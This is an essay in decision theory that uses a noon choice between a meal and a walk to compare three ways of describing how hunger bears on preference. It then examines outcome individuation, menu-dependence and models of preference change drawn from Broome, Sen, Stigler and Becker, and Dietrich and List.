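# Do Preferences Depend on What an Agent Observes? Hunger, Eating and the Description of Choices

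## One eater and three descriptions of what she wants

Decision theory studies how agents choose and how they ought to choose. Its standard account explains a choice by what the agent believes and prefers, and it usually assumes her preferences are settled before she chooses. Appetite does not fit this account easily. A person takes the food in front of her when she is hungry but turns it down an hour after lunch. Perhaps her preference between eating and not eating changes with what she feels. Perhaps she has a single preference, for eating when hungry, and only her circumstances have changed. Or perhaps she wants something more basic than food, such as energy, and takes her hunger as a sign that she is short of it. The question is whether these descriptions differ in more than wording and, if so, how to tell them apart.

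### Preference, utility and history

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". Most philosophers take X and Y to be propositions, that is, ways the world might be. Economists commonly take them to be bundles of goods. This causes a problem for food, as it does for other goods, because whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to make a fire, a shelter or a sculpture.

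A utility is a number attached to each item so that a preferred item gets a higher number. If the agent also ranks gambles, the numbers can represent more than the order of her preferences. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each possible result's utility multiplied by its probability, so an even chance of a result worth 4 or one worth 0 has an expected utility of 2. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that gives the conditions under which expected utility matches an agent's preferences. She must be able to rank any two gambles, and her rankings must not be circular. Mixing two gambles with the same third one must not change which of them she prefers. And for any three gambles in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst must be exactly as good to her as the middle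 one. A utility function whose expected value agrees with all her preferences exists if and only if she meets these conditions. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

An observation is what the agent takes in at a given time, such as a pang of hunger. A history is the sequence of her observations and actions so far, which Bowling and colleagues write as o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, defines a history similarly, as a record of past conditions and consumption that ends with the condition just observed. Haskell studies people whose attitudes to time and risk depend on their past. In the worst case, everything that has happened to them affects what they want next, but usually most of it does not. Haskell merges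 two histories if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they stay equivalent after every further step. An eater's whole morning of coffee, meetings and toast may then be summarized by whether she now feels hungry.

### The choice at noon

Suppose a person either eats a meal (M) or takes a walk (W) at noon. Just beforehand, she feels either hungry (H) or sated (S). She eats when she is hungry and walks when she is sated.

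Under description A, she has two rankings. When she is hungry, the meal is worth 5 to her and the walk 2. When she is sated, the meal is worth 1 and the walk still 2. This is an observation-dependent preference, since she ranks the same options differently depending on what she has observed. Between a hungry noon and a sated one, she undergoes a preference change in the strict sense, meaning that one ranking replaces another while the description of the options stays fixed. Spohn describes appetite this way in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, saying that his desire for food "changes several times a day because of food and digestion".

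On description B, she has one ranking of pairs of a feeling and an action: (H,M) = 5, (H,W) = 2, (S,M) = 1, (S,W) = 2. A meal after a pang and a meal without one are different items in this ranking, which never changes, so her preference is observation-independent.

In Description C, her wants about energy are fixed, and a pang is only evidence that her energy is low. A meal is worth 5.5 to her if her energy is low and 0.5 if it is fine, and a walk is worth 2 either way. She thinks low energy has probability 0.9 after a pang and 0.1 without one. Her expected utility for the meal is therefore 0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 after a pang and 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1 without one.

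| | Meal, hungry | Walk, hungry | Meal, sated | Walk, sated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two rankings | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B: one ranking of pairs | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C: fixed wants about energy | 4.95 + 0.05 = 5 | 2 | 0.55 + 0.45 = 1 | 2 |

The rows agree in every column, so someone watching her at noon would see her do the same things whichever description were true. The descriptions differ in what the pang changes. Spohn represents a single decision as an agent at a certain time, together with her options, probabilities and utilities. Under A, her utilities differ between a noon when she is full and one when she is hungry, and under C, her probabilities differ. Under B, her ranking and her beliefs about energy stay the same, and the pang only determines which two of the four pairs she can still have.

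Under description C, her preference for the meal over the walk still comes and goes, but only in the way that someone stops preferring fluoride toothpaste once she no longer believes that fluoride prevents cavities (the encyclopedia's example). Spohn calls such a preference extrinsic because it rests on a belief about what the preferred thing leads to. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* sorts models by what they allow to change: the agent's information alone, her information and prior beliefs, or her basic desires too. Description C needs only the first kind of model, while description A, at face value, needs the third.

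C also fits a model by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In this model, an agent has conditional preferences, which she holds now about what to have if some condition comes about. When she learns that the condition holds, her conditional preference becomes unconditional, but the value she puts on each fully specified way the world could be does not change. At eleven o'clock, C's eater already prefers a meal to a walk on the supposition that she will feel a pang. When she feels one at noon, that preference becomes unconditional.

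Anyone who has B can get A by holding the feeling fixed and comparing the two actions. Haskell does this in general, starting from one "grand preference" over pairs of a history and a plan and deriving from it a separate ranking of plans for each history. But A is not enough to get B. Each of A's rankings has its own zero and unit, so the sated values could be changed to M = 11 and W = 12, and she would still take the walk. The same change to B would put a sated walk (12) above a hungry meal (5), reversing their original order. B therefore includes a claim that A does not, that being hungry and eating is better for her than being sated and walking.

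It seems reasonable to allow that she might have a preference of that kind, without assuming that she must. At noon she cannot choose to have felt something else, but people seem to have preferences between things they cannot choose between, such as which lottery prize they win. Haskell also treats comparisons across histories as meaningful, for instance between the same plan after a traumatic past and after a happy one. This leaves open whether choices other than the one at noon could reveal such a preference.

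Haskell's framework can also express the difference between A and C. Under extra assumptions, Haskell divides what the agent retains of her past into a part that bears on prediction and the evaluation of risk, and a part that bears on present enjoyment and attitudes to time. The pang is classed as belief in C and as taste in A. Her preferences alone don't determine this division, though. It also depends on how the modeller decides which memories count as the same in different physical states, and how the formulas extend beyond the cases that her preferences settle.

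### The pang and the need

The word "hungry" can refer to a feeling or to a shortage of energy. H is the feeling, which low energy usually causes. Only C mentions low energy, so A and B could be true of a creature that felt hunger but had no metabolism.

Feeling hungry, needing food and eating do not always go together. *The Psychology of Hunger*, a chapter from a psychology textbook, recounts a test of two patients who had no memory of anything more than a minute old. When researchers offered them a second lunch 20 minutes after a normal one, both readily ate it, and they usually ate a third 20 minutes after that, though their bodies can hardly have been short of food. The chapter takes this to mean that the decision to eat depends partly on remembering the last meal. Two patients are not many, but if that interpretation is right, "sated" describes some of the eater's history as well as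 a sensation in the stomach. The opposite mismatch, needing food without feeling hungry, is familiar to parents. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the writer's children become grumpy rather than hungry after skipping a meal, and are surprised when they take their first bite.

The encyclopedia cites the link between blood sugar and feeding as one reason to think that preferences really change, though it grants that people can often resist the urge. This is weak support for A over C. If low blood sugar causes a pang, and the pang makes her think it more likely that she needs food, C predicts the same correlation with no change in her basic wants.

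A more awkward issue is whether the pang is something she observes and then responds to, or is already a want. In *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, Matthen argues that hunger is a psychological state that serves the body's energy balance, and that it is itself a "pure underived desire to eat". If so, A is close to a truism, since her desire for food varies with her desire for food. C would also get the psychology wrong, because it derives her wish to eat from a wish for energy. *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017), by contrast, sharply separates desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food, partly because experiments suggest that the two influence action differently. A drive might then push her towards the meal without changing anything that belongs in a table of her wants. The noon example requires only that hunger feels like something and that she notices the feeling.

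### Wants that change with observations, and wants about them

"Observation-dependent" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean that a person's wants change with what she observes, as in description A. It can also mean that her wants are about her observations, so that she cares only about what she feels, sees and does.

Bowling and colleagues study preferences whose objects are observations. They ask when a reward function, the numerical score that stands for what an agent wants in machine learning, can capture a goal. They begin with preferences over histories or, strictly, over probability distributions over histories. These preferences refer only to the agent's stream of observations and actions, not to the world outside it, and the paper calls such goals subjective. Its "objective" goals belong to a designer, who has her own stream of observations, and are not about the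 world itself.

Description B has this form, since each of its pairs is a history one step long. Under B, the eater's wants are therefore about her observations but never change with them. Under A, her ranking changes with her observations, but it ranks a meal and a walk, not feelings. Under C, her wants are fixed and concern energy, so they are observation-dependent in neither sense. Wants can also be observation-dependent in both senses, as when someone ordinarily likes to feel full but would rather feel nothing after bad news. In this terminology, a preference counts as observation-dependent only if the ranking changes with observations, as it does in A.

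### Why the description matters

Suppose that at breakfast she must book either a lunch or a guided walk for noon, and that she has a 50% chance of feeling a pang by then. On B, the lunch has an expected utility of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, against 2 for the walk. Keeping both open until noon would be better still, at 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5. C gives the same figures. A gives no figures unless we specify which of her rankings counts at breakfast. If she has just eaten and uses her sated ranking, she values the lunch at 1 and books the walk, which she regrets half the time because she is hungry at noon. *Predicting Hunger* (1998), a study of snacks chosen a week ahead, starts from the principle that the relevant preferences are those that will prevail when the consequences occur. This principle is sensible, but it is an addition to A, and she would also need a common scale to average her two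 rankings. Spohn is more pessimistic, and argues that even a full tree of an agent's possible later beliefs and utilities omits something she needs in order to decide rationally now.

The descriptions also expose her to different criticism. All three make her choices consistent. Those choices would seem contradictory to an onlooker who recorded only that she chose the meal over the walk on Monday and the walk over the meal on Tuesday, since preferring X to Y rules out preferring Y to X. Only C allows for the mistake of eating on bad evidence, which she makes if her pangs follow the clock and not her energy, because the 0.9 is then wrong. B could excuse almost any pattern of choice by adding detail to the options, unless something limits which details count.

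A friend who cooks for her, or a program that infers preferences from behaviour, could predict what she will do next noon equally well from any of the three descriptions. But the descriptions differ on how to help her. Under C, she would benefit from a gauge that measured her energy directly, because one hunger pang in ten misleads her, but she would have no use for it under A or B as they stand.

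## How finely may the options be described?

Description B makes the eater consistent by treating a meal after a pang and a meal without one as different outcomes. Philosophers use the term "individuation of outcomes" for deciding which differences make two outcomes count as separate objects of preference. This matters because a modeller who may draw any distinction she likes can make anyone look consistent, even someone who chooses at random.

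Redescription poses the clearest threat to transitivity. If a person's preferences are transitive and she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then she also prefers X to Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two well-known arguments that rational preferences are transitive. One is the money pump. If a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers, a dealer can trade with her until she has the stamp she started with and is thirty cents poorer. The other argument, from the philosopher Donald Davidson, compares "preferred to" with "longer than". If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what we meant by measuring length with numbers. Both arguments assume that we can tell whether an item is the same one as before.

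### Making an inconsistency disappear

The philosopher John Broome raised the problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the case of a traveller called Maurice, which Mamou recounts in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018). Maurice stays at home when the alternative is going to Rome, and goes to Rome when the alternative is mountaineering. But given a choice between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, so his preferences seem to run in a circle.

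Maurice might answer that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he stayed at home instead of visiting Rome. "Staying at home" then covers two outcomes: home when the alternative was Rome (Hr) and home when the alternative was mountaineering (Hm). He ranks Hr above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above Hm, so his preferences are not circular.

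The eater's reversal disappears in the same way once her feelings are part of the options. But this method works on any record of choices, even one produced by tossing a coin. We can label every option with the occasion on which it was available, then assign a utility of 1 to each labelled option the person took and 0 to each one she turned down. On every occasion, she took the option with the highest utility. No two of her choices can conflict, because no labelled option appears on two occasions.

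Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, discuss a version in which each option is labelled with the menu, the set of options on offer. Taking an apple from a tray of one apple and ten pears is then a different option from taking one from a tray of two apples and ten pears. They point out that nobody could violate the usual consistency conditions under this description, so the conditions are no longer interesting. Broome calls this the emptiness problem.

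Transitivity still applies to Maurice's four outcomes, but only through comparisons that he can never face as choices. For example, his ranking implies that he prefers Hr to mountaineering, but nobody can offer him that choice, because staying at home is Hm when mountaineering is the alternative. Broome calls preferences that can guide a choice "practical", and he objects that transitivity no longer constrains them. Similarly, the eater can't choose at noon between a hungry meal and a sated walk.

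Maurice can still lose money under the new description. Suppose he is at home and will pay a small fee for any improvement. A dealer offers him mountaineering, which turns his evening at home into Hm, so he pays to go. He pays again to exchange the mountains for Rome, and a third time to exchange Rome for home. If home counts as a single outcome, he has paid three fees for nothing. If Hm counts as a separate outcome, he has moved from the worst of his four outcomes to the best, and the dealer can return him to the worst by offering mountaineering again. We therefore can't use the money pump to decide how finely to describe his options, because we need a description before we can say whether he got anything for his money.

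The constraint on the eater's choices weakens gradually as the descriptions get finer. Suppose an onlooker records thirty of her noons. If he labels them by feeling, he has two groups of about fifteen, and she must make the same choice throughout each group unless she is indifferent. That is still a serious constraint. If he adds the day of the week, he has fourteen groups of about two. If he adds the date, each noon is in its own group, and her choices are no longer constrained.

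Bhattacharyya and colleagues make this precise for menus. For each option, they specify which menus don't change what choosing it amounts to. Their framework reduces to the ordinary consistency conditions if menus never make a difference, while a single ranking fits any pattern of choice if they always do. The interesting cases are in between, but the framework takes the specification as given, so we can't use it to work out which specification is right for a particular person.

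Jeffrey's theory keeps coarse and fine descriptions of an outcome consistent, but it does not avoid the problem, because someone still has to say which features of the choice matter to the agent. In the theory, a coarsely described outcome is worth the average of its finer versions, weighted by their probabilities. If half of the eater's meals follow a pang, then on B's numbers "a meal" is worth 3, like the lunch she might book at breakfast. But at noon she knows how she feels, so the meal she is choosing is worth either 5 or 1, not 3. Mamou considers the same solution for Maurice and finds that it fails for much the same reason.

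### Frog legs, the last apple and the weather

In several famous examples, sensible people violate Chernoff's consistency condition until we describe their options more fully. Under this condition, a person who takes X and rejects Y when choosing from a small set must not take Y from a larger set that still contains X.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the best-known example in 1957. A diner sees steak and fish on a menu and orders the fish. The waiter then tells him that the restaurant also has fried snails and frog legs, which the menu left out by mistake. The diner changes his order to steak. He doesn't want frog legs, but he believes that only good restaurants serve them or cook steak well. Suppose that fish is worth 3 to him, good steak 5 and bad steak 0. If he first thinks the steak has a 40% chance of being good, its expected utility is 2 and he orders fish. If learning about the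 frog legs raises his estimate to 80%, the steak's expected utility is 4 and he orders it.

The economist Amartya Sen added examples in which the menu matters for other reasons. In one, a party guest takes a pear from a tray of several pears and one apple, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. He prefers apples but thinks it rude to take the last one. Politeness can even make a person's choices circular. In another of Sen's examples, a host lets a guest choose one of two desserts and keeps the other for herself. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple and, to be polite, a small apple over a big one.

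Bhattacharyya and colleagues divide such cases into two kinds. The diner has "menu-dependent information", because he learns something about the steak from the menu, though his concern with quality can be described without mentioning the menu. The party guest has "menu-dependent criteria", because his rule against taking the only fruit of its type makes no sense until we know what else is on the tray.

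The diner resembles the eater under description C, because he takes frog legs as evidence about the kitchen just as she takes a pang as evidence about her energy. A modeller could also follow the pattern of description A and give him two rankings of steak and fish, one for menus with frog legs and one for menus without. This would fit his orders equally well, but it would be an odd account of him, since he would presumably also switch to steak if a friend praised the chef.

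The party guest is closer to description B. A second apple changes what he would be doing if he took one, just as a pang of hunger changes what the eater would be doing if she ate. The resemblance isn't perfect, because we can describe eating when hungry without listing the alternatives to the meal.

According to Bhattacharyya and colleagues, Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura make the guest consistent in another way. They keep the description of the fruit the same but remove whatever manners forbid from the menu, so the last apple is no longer an option. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people break such rules when they want something enough. A man who loves mangoes and has not had one for five years may well take the last one. This approach would suit appetite even less, because feeling full does not forbid anything, and people who feel full can still eat pudding.

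The case closest to hunger is in one of their footnotes. A consumer chooses cold salad over hot soup when the weather is very warm and soup over salad when it is cold. Both dishes are available each time, so the menu doesn't explain the change. The choices seem inconsistent because the description of the options leaves out the weather.

In this respect, hunger is a more basic difficulty than the frog legs. Chernoff's condition applies to a choice function, which gives one answer for each menu. At noon the menu is always a meal or a walk, but her choice depends on whether she is hungry. An onlooker who ignores feelings must therefore either record that she chooses both, which would normally mean that she is indifferent, or concede that she has no choice function. She is hardly indifferent if getting a walk when hungry would annoy her. So the onlooker has to include her feelings, or something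 correlated with them, in the description of the options before he can ask whether she is consistent.

This fits the conclusion Sen drew from his own examples in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), that we can't determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues agree, even though their framework removes the inconsistencies. To apply the framework to the party guest, we must already know that he cares about manners.

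### Three ways to limit redescription

Mamou sets out two possible limits proposed by Broome. His principle of individuation counts two outcomes as different if and only if some difference between them could make it rational to prefer one to the other. His requirement of indifference lets people draw as many distinctions as they like, but they must be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference makes it rational to prefer one. Suppose the fear of looking like a coward is no reason for Maurice to prefer Hr to Hm. The principle of individuation then treats them as a single outcome, and his preferences are circular again. The requirement of indifference treats them as two outcomes that he ought to value equally, so he is still irrational, because he ranks one at the top and the other at the bottom.

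Hunger easily meets the principle's condition. It is rational to prefer eating when hungry to eating when sated, if only because the food tastes better and the pang goes away. Since the principle is stated with "if and only if", the two meals must be described as different options. An onlooker who writes down "meal" both times has described the options too coarsely, and the change of preference in description A is partly a result of that coarseness.

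Suppose the eater is equally hungry every day, but takes the meal on Tuesdays and the walk on Wednesdays. If the canteen cooks better food on Tuesdays, or her sister joins her then, we should include the food or her sister's company in the description and leave out the day. If the days don't differ in any such way, Broome would count a meal on Tuesday and a meal on Wednesday as the same outcome, because the day alone doesn't make a meal better. In that case, she has either changed her preference or been inconsistent.

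Pettit (1991), in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology*, relies instead on what the agent cares about. According to Mamou, Pettit argues that people are moved by the properties of a prospect, not by the prospect as a whole. For example, John wants to go to the cinema, but his mother hoped to spend the evening with him, so the outing has one property he wants and another he doesn't. Outcomes therefore count as different when they differ in properties that matter to the person choosing.

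If the eater cares about relief from hunger, as in description B, then hungry and sated meals are different outcomes for her. If she cares only about energy, as in description C, they differ only when her energy does, and a meal after a misleading pang is the same outcome as a meal without one. So Pettit's criterion separates outcomes differently under B and C, which seems right, because she wants different things in each. If she sincerely cares about eating on a Tuesday, for no further reason, Pettit would have to count the Tuesday meal as a separate outcome, but Broome would not.

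It is hard to find out what she cares about. If our only evidence is that she eats on Tuesdays and walks on Wednesdays, we can always invent a concern to match, and the emptiness problem returns. Hudík's *When x Becomes x′* formalizes a similar idea and has the same gap. It treats two options as the same for a person if they are equal in every perceived feature she pays attention to. A cube of butter may be the same object the day before its expiry date and the day after, but most shoppers would treat the two as different options. Hudík gives each feature a 1 if the person attends to it and a 0 if she doesn't. With the features in the order dish, feeling, day, an eater with (1, 1, 0) treats hungry meals on Tuesday and Wednesday as the same, and one with (1, 1, 1) treats them as different. We have to find the ones and zeros some other way, because the formula doesn't determine them.

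In "Rational Preference" (1996), James Dreier wants another preference of Maurice's to support the distinction he draws. Dreier asks whether Maurice prefers hiking to staying at home because he cares how hiking relates to that alternative. If Maurice never noticed that his preferences ran in a circle, or noticed and didn't care, they are irrational after all. In Mamou's reconstruction, the test is whether Maurice would prefer Hr to mountaineering if he could somehow choose between them.

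The corresponding question for the eater is whether she would rather be hungry and eat than be sated and walk. On B's numbers she would, by 5 to 2, and this is the claim that B adds to A. But a reasonable person could say no because she dislikes being hungry. Suppose she values a hungry meal at 3, a hungry walk at 0, a sated meal at 4 and a sated walk at 5. She eats when hungry and walks when sated, and her feelings matter to her, but she fails the test because she values the sated walk more than the hungry meal.

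Mamou makes a similar objection with a traveller called Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers skiing to staying at home, and Rome to skiing. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she feels homesick there. Her choices still seem reasonable, even though there is no reason to expect her to prefer Hr to the mountains, because she is responding to a special feature of Rome.

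A better question for the eater is whether her feeling makes either action better or worse for her. If a meal and a walk were each worth the same to her hungry or sated, a single ranking would lead her to the same choice every noon, or to a tie. So an eater with one ranking who reliably switches must value at least one of the two actions differently. The same question works for Tuesdays. By Dreier's standard, her choices make sense if she says that lunch is simply better on a Tuesday, but not if she has no answer. Mamou objects that people would have to make a great many imaginary comparisons to justify themselves this way. That is a fair worry about complicated choices, but the noon example requires only two comparisons.

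### Does Broome's limit condemn too much?

The woman who loves Tuesdays makes no factual mistake and harms nobody, so it may seem overbearing to call her preference irrational. Decision theory usually avoids such judgements. Its axioms require only that preferences be consistent with one another, so people can want whatever they like.

Broome takes up this objection in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). A Humean, or follower of David Hume, believes that no preference is irrational in itself, even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. An extreme Humean sets no further limits, while a moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as intransitive ones, or preferring the means that lead to a worse result when the means themselves don't matter.

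Broome replies that the moderate Humean's position is unstable. If nothing limits redescription, transitivity does not constrain practical preferences, and she has in effect become an extreme Humean. If she accepts his limit, she has to say that certain preferences are irrational on their own, such as one between two meals that differ only in the day of the week, and she is then no longer a Humean. So Broome thinks that anyone who wants transitivity to matter has to accept the substantive standard.

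The first half of this argument is hard to reject, because the ones and zeros above so easily made a coin-tosser consistent. Mamou disputes the second half, arguing that any use of decision theory assumes a description that already includes everything the agent cares about, and that the axioms apply within that description. On this view, if Maurice cares about looking like a coward, he has four outcomes and his preferences aren't circular; otherwise he has three outcomes and is irrational. A separate theory of representation would determine the right description, and moderate Humeans, as such, have no view on that theory.

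This seems to move Broome's problem without solving it. In an experiment that Mamou also discusses, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But most also preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to the certain death of 400. The numbers of survivors and deaths are the same in both choices, but the answers are inconsistent only if "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same outcome. Someone has to decide whether they do, and Mamou concedes that an argument against Humeans might still succeed at that stage.

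Pettit and Dreier give the moderate Humean a better answer. She can limit redescription to what a person in fact cares about, without judging whether the person ought to care about it. Someone who has never thought about the day of the week doesn't care about Tuesdays, even if it would be convenient for her to say she does once we point out her inconsistency. Broome is still right that any pattern of practical preferences would be rational for somebody, if she cared about enough details. But it doesn't follow that the pattern is rational for everyone who shows it. The Humean has to give up showing that people are irrational from their choices alone, which Sen had already argued nobody could do.

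Broome's standard would still be useful where we have no good evidence of what someone cares about and must guess which distinctions are worth drawing. We hardly need it for hunger. People complain of hunger, plan around it and enjoy their food more because of it, so we have plenty of reason to think they care whether they are hungry or full when they eat.

Even so, including the feeling in the options doesn't guarantee a fixed ranking of them. Suppose a friend asks the eater, just after a large lunch, whether she would rather be hungry and eat tomorrow or be sated and walk. The thought of food repels her, and she chooses the walk. Before dinner, the friend asks the same question about tomorrow, and she chooses the meal. Her ranking has reversed, even though both options included how she would feel tomorrow. A modeller could add the feeling she had when she answered, but that feeling is not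 part of anything that would happen to her tomorrow, and it is hard to see why it should make tomorrow's meal a different meal.

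## What might stay fixed when wants change

The friend who asked the eater about tomorrow got one answer after lunch and the opposite before dinner. Something about the eater had changed in between, but her most basic wants may have stayed the same. Perhaps she learned something new about how to get what she wanted. Perhaps food does more for her when she is hungry, or she notices different things about a meal at different times. Some philosophers think that such explanations are not always enough, and that people's most basic wants sometimes change.

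### New information about fixed ends

Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, distinguish extrinsic preferences, such as one for fluoride toothpaste, from intrinsic preferences, which don't depend on any other consideration. Someone may order fish because she likes it better than meat, which is an intrinsic preference, or because she thinks avoiding meat will lower her cholesterol, which is an extrinsic one. Standard decision theory allows her to switch to meat if she learns that her cholesterol is fine, but not if she has just stopped liking fish.

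Description C explains appetite in this way, since the eater's wants about energy never change. We can test this explanation by giving her better information than the pang. Suppose a reliable gauge shows her, just after a pang, that her energy is fine. Under C, the probability of low energy drops to 0, so the meal is worth 0.5 to her and the walk 2, and she stops wanting the meal. Under description B, she enjoys food because of the pang, which she still has, so the meal is still worth 5 and she eats it.

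In the opposite case, where she feels no pang but the gauge shows that her energy is low, C's eater takes the meal (5.5 against 2) and B's eater takes the walk (2 against 1). Over several noons, C's choices follow the gauge, while A's and B's follow the pang. The test can therefore distinguish information from taste, but it can't distinguish one fixed taste for eating when hungry from two tastes that alternate.

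The test assumes that she trusts the gauge. C's eater takes the meal whenever she thinks the probability of low energy is above 0.3, the point at which the meal is worth 0.3 × 5.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 2. Suppose she believes that the gauge is right 95% of the time and that its errors have nothing to do with her pangs. After a pang and a reading of "fine", Bayes's rule puts the probability of low energy at (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), or about 0.32. The meal is then worth about 2.1, so she eats it, even though she cares only about energy. With a gauge that is right 99% of the time, the probability is about 0.08, the meal is worth about 0.9, and she walks. An experimenter with the less accurate gauge would mistake her for someone who enjoys relief from hunger.

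The test also assumes that the reading changes only her beliefs, and that she would be eating for energy. If the reading made the pang fade, B's eater would walk as well. And someone else might take a pang as a sign that food will taste good, which an energy gauge doesn't measure. So if she eats after a reading of "fine", we can reject the claim that she eats only for energy, but we can't reject every explanation based on information.

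She may want both energy and relief. To find out, we could raise the value of the walk until she gives up the meal, once with the reading and once without it. If she cares only about energy, she switches to the walk at a value of 5 without the reading and 0.5 with it. If she cares only about relief, she switches at the same value both times.

Information doesn't easily explain her answers to the friend. A hunger pang this evening is no evidence about her energy tomorrow, and the friend had already specified how she would feel. It is plausible that being hungry reminds her how good food is to a hungry person, but in that case her memory of a feeling comes and goes, not her evidence about energy.

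Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, raise a more general objection. A person who learns by Bayes's rule rules possibilities out permanently, so information seems unable to explain why someone switches back and forth. This is less of a problem for hunger than it sounds, because an eater's energy on Monday and her energy on Tuesday are separate facts. Dietrich and List would reply that there are then far too many possibilities. Thirty noons with either low or fine energy make more than a billion possible sequences. But C's eater never has to consider them all, since she needs only today's probability to choose today's lunch.

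### Fixed tastes and changing costs

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists Stigler and Becker propose that tastes hardly change over time or differ between people. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. On their view, people's behaviour changes because getting what they want becomes cheaper or more expensive.

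In Stigler and Becker's model, people combine the goods they buy with time and skill to produce "commodities", such as the appreciation of music. Utility depends only on the amounts of these commodities, U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), and this function never changes. Each commodity has a "shadow price", which is the value of the goods and time the person needs to produce one more unit.

Someone who listens to a lot of good music builds up "consumption capital", so she gets more appreciation from each hour of listening. This lowers the shadow price of appreciation, and she consumes more of it even though her tastes haven't changed. Heroin use instead runs down the user's capital, so each unit of euphoria takes more heroin. If users' demand for euphoria doesn't fall much as its shadow price rises, they use increasing amounts of heroin while getting less euphoria.

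Stigler and Becker don't discuss hunger, but we can extend their model to it. Suppose the commodity is comfort, and a meal produces 5 units of it on an empty stomach and 1 unit on a full one, while a walk always produces 2. If a unit of comfort is always worth 1 to her, we get B's numbers from one unchanging taste. At $10 a meal, comfort costs her $2 a unit when she is hungry and $10 a unit when she is full. Unlike B, this model offers a reason why a meal is worth less to her when she is full, which is that it produces less comfort.

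It also implies something about food prices that we can check. The heroin user responds to a falling return by using more, but a full person eats less. Suppose the eater buys food by weight, and comfort is proportional to the amount she eats. In Stigler and Becker's model, she will then eat less when full only if her demand for comfort is elastic, meaning that a 10% rise in its price cuts the amount she wants by more than 10%. But a 10% rise in food prices also raises the price of comfort by 10%, so it should cut her food purchases by more than 10%. That seems unlikely for ordinary lunches. A defender could reply that her last meal is still giving her comfort, so she has less need of another. This is sensible, but it is a different model, and we would need to know how quickly the comfort wears off to test it.

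Information also matters in this theory. Stigler and Becker remark that berries are not food to a person who doesn't know whether they are poisonous. So reading the gauge could lead the eater to skip her meal if she uses food to produce energy, but would make no difference if she uses it to produce comfort. Her tastes could be fixed in either case. But her answers to the friend are still puzzling, because tomorrow's meal will produce the same comfort whether the friend asks her after lunch or before dinner.

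### A fixed ranking of properties

Dietrich and List's theory does account for those answers. In it, an option has many properties, but only some of them are "motivationally salient", or able to move the agent, at a given time. An earlier paper of theirs, *A model of non-informational preference change* (2009), similarly treats options as points in a space of many dimensions, only some of which affect the agent's preferences. The newer model holds fixed a ranking of sets of properties, which they call the weighing relation.

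Let K be the set of properties that are salient to her now. She likes option x at least as much as option y if and only if

{properties in K that x has} ≥ {properties in K that y has},

where ≥ is the weighing relation. If K changes, her preference between x and y can change even though ≥ does not.

Suppose that the meal is filling and the walk is refreshing. Both properties are salient to the eater when she is hungry, but only "refreshing" is salient when she is sated. Her weighing relation is

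{filling, refreshing} > {filling} > {refreshing} > { }.

When she is hungry, she compares {filling} with {refreshing} and takes the meal. When she is sated, the meal has no salient properties, so she compares { } with {refreshing} and takes the walk. Her answers to the friend follow the same pattern. The fact that tomorrow's meal will be filling counts in its favour when she answers before dinner, but not when she answers after lunch, even though she will be hungry when she eats it.

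The model yields more predictions if we add a picnic, which is both filling and refreshing, and staying at her desk, which is neither.

| Option | Salient properties and rank when hungry | Salient properties and rank when sated |
|---|---|---|
| Picnic | filling, refreshing: first | refreshing: joint first |
| Meal | filling: second | none: joint last |
| Walk | refreshing: third | refreshing: joint first |
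| Desk | none: last | none: joint last |

Dietrich and List prove that a single weighing relation can generate all of an agent's changing rankings if and only if two axioms hold. The first is that she is indifferent between options with the same salient properties. The sated eater, for example, doesn't mind whether she eats or stays at her desk. The second is that when more properties become salient, her preference between two options that have none of the new properties stays the same. Hunger makes "filling" salient, but neither the walk nor the desk is filling, so if she prefers the walk to the desk when sated, she must still prefer it when hungry.

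The theorem also requires that if two sets of properties can each be salient, the properties they share can be salient on their own. Without this condition, {filling} might rank above { } in one state and below it in another, and no single weighing relation would fit both.

Real hunger may not fit this small version of the model. A full person usually minds a second lunch more than sitting at her desk, and a hungry person may feel too weak for a walk and prefer to sit. We could also make "heavy" salient when she is full and "restful" salient when she is hungry. Each addition makes the model more realistic but also easier to fit to whatever she does.

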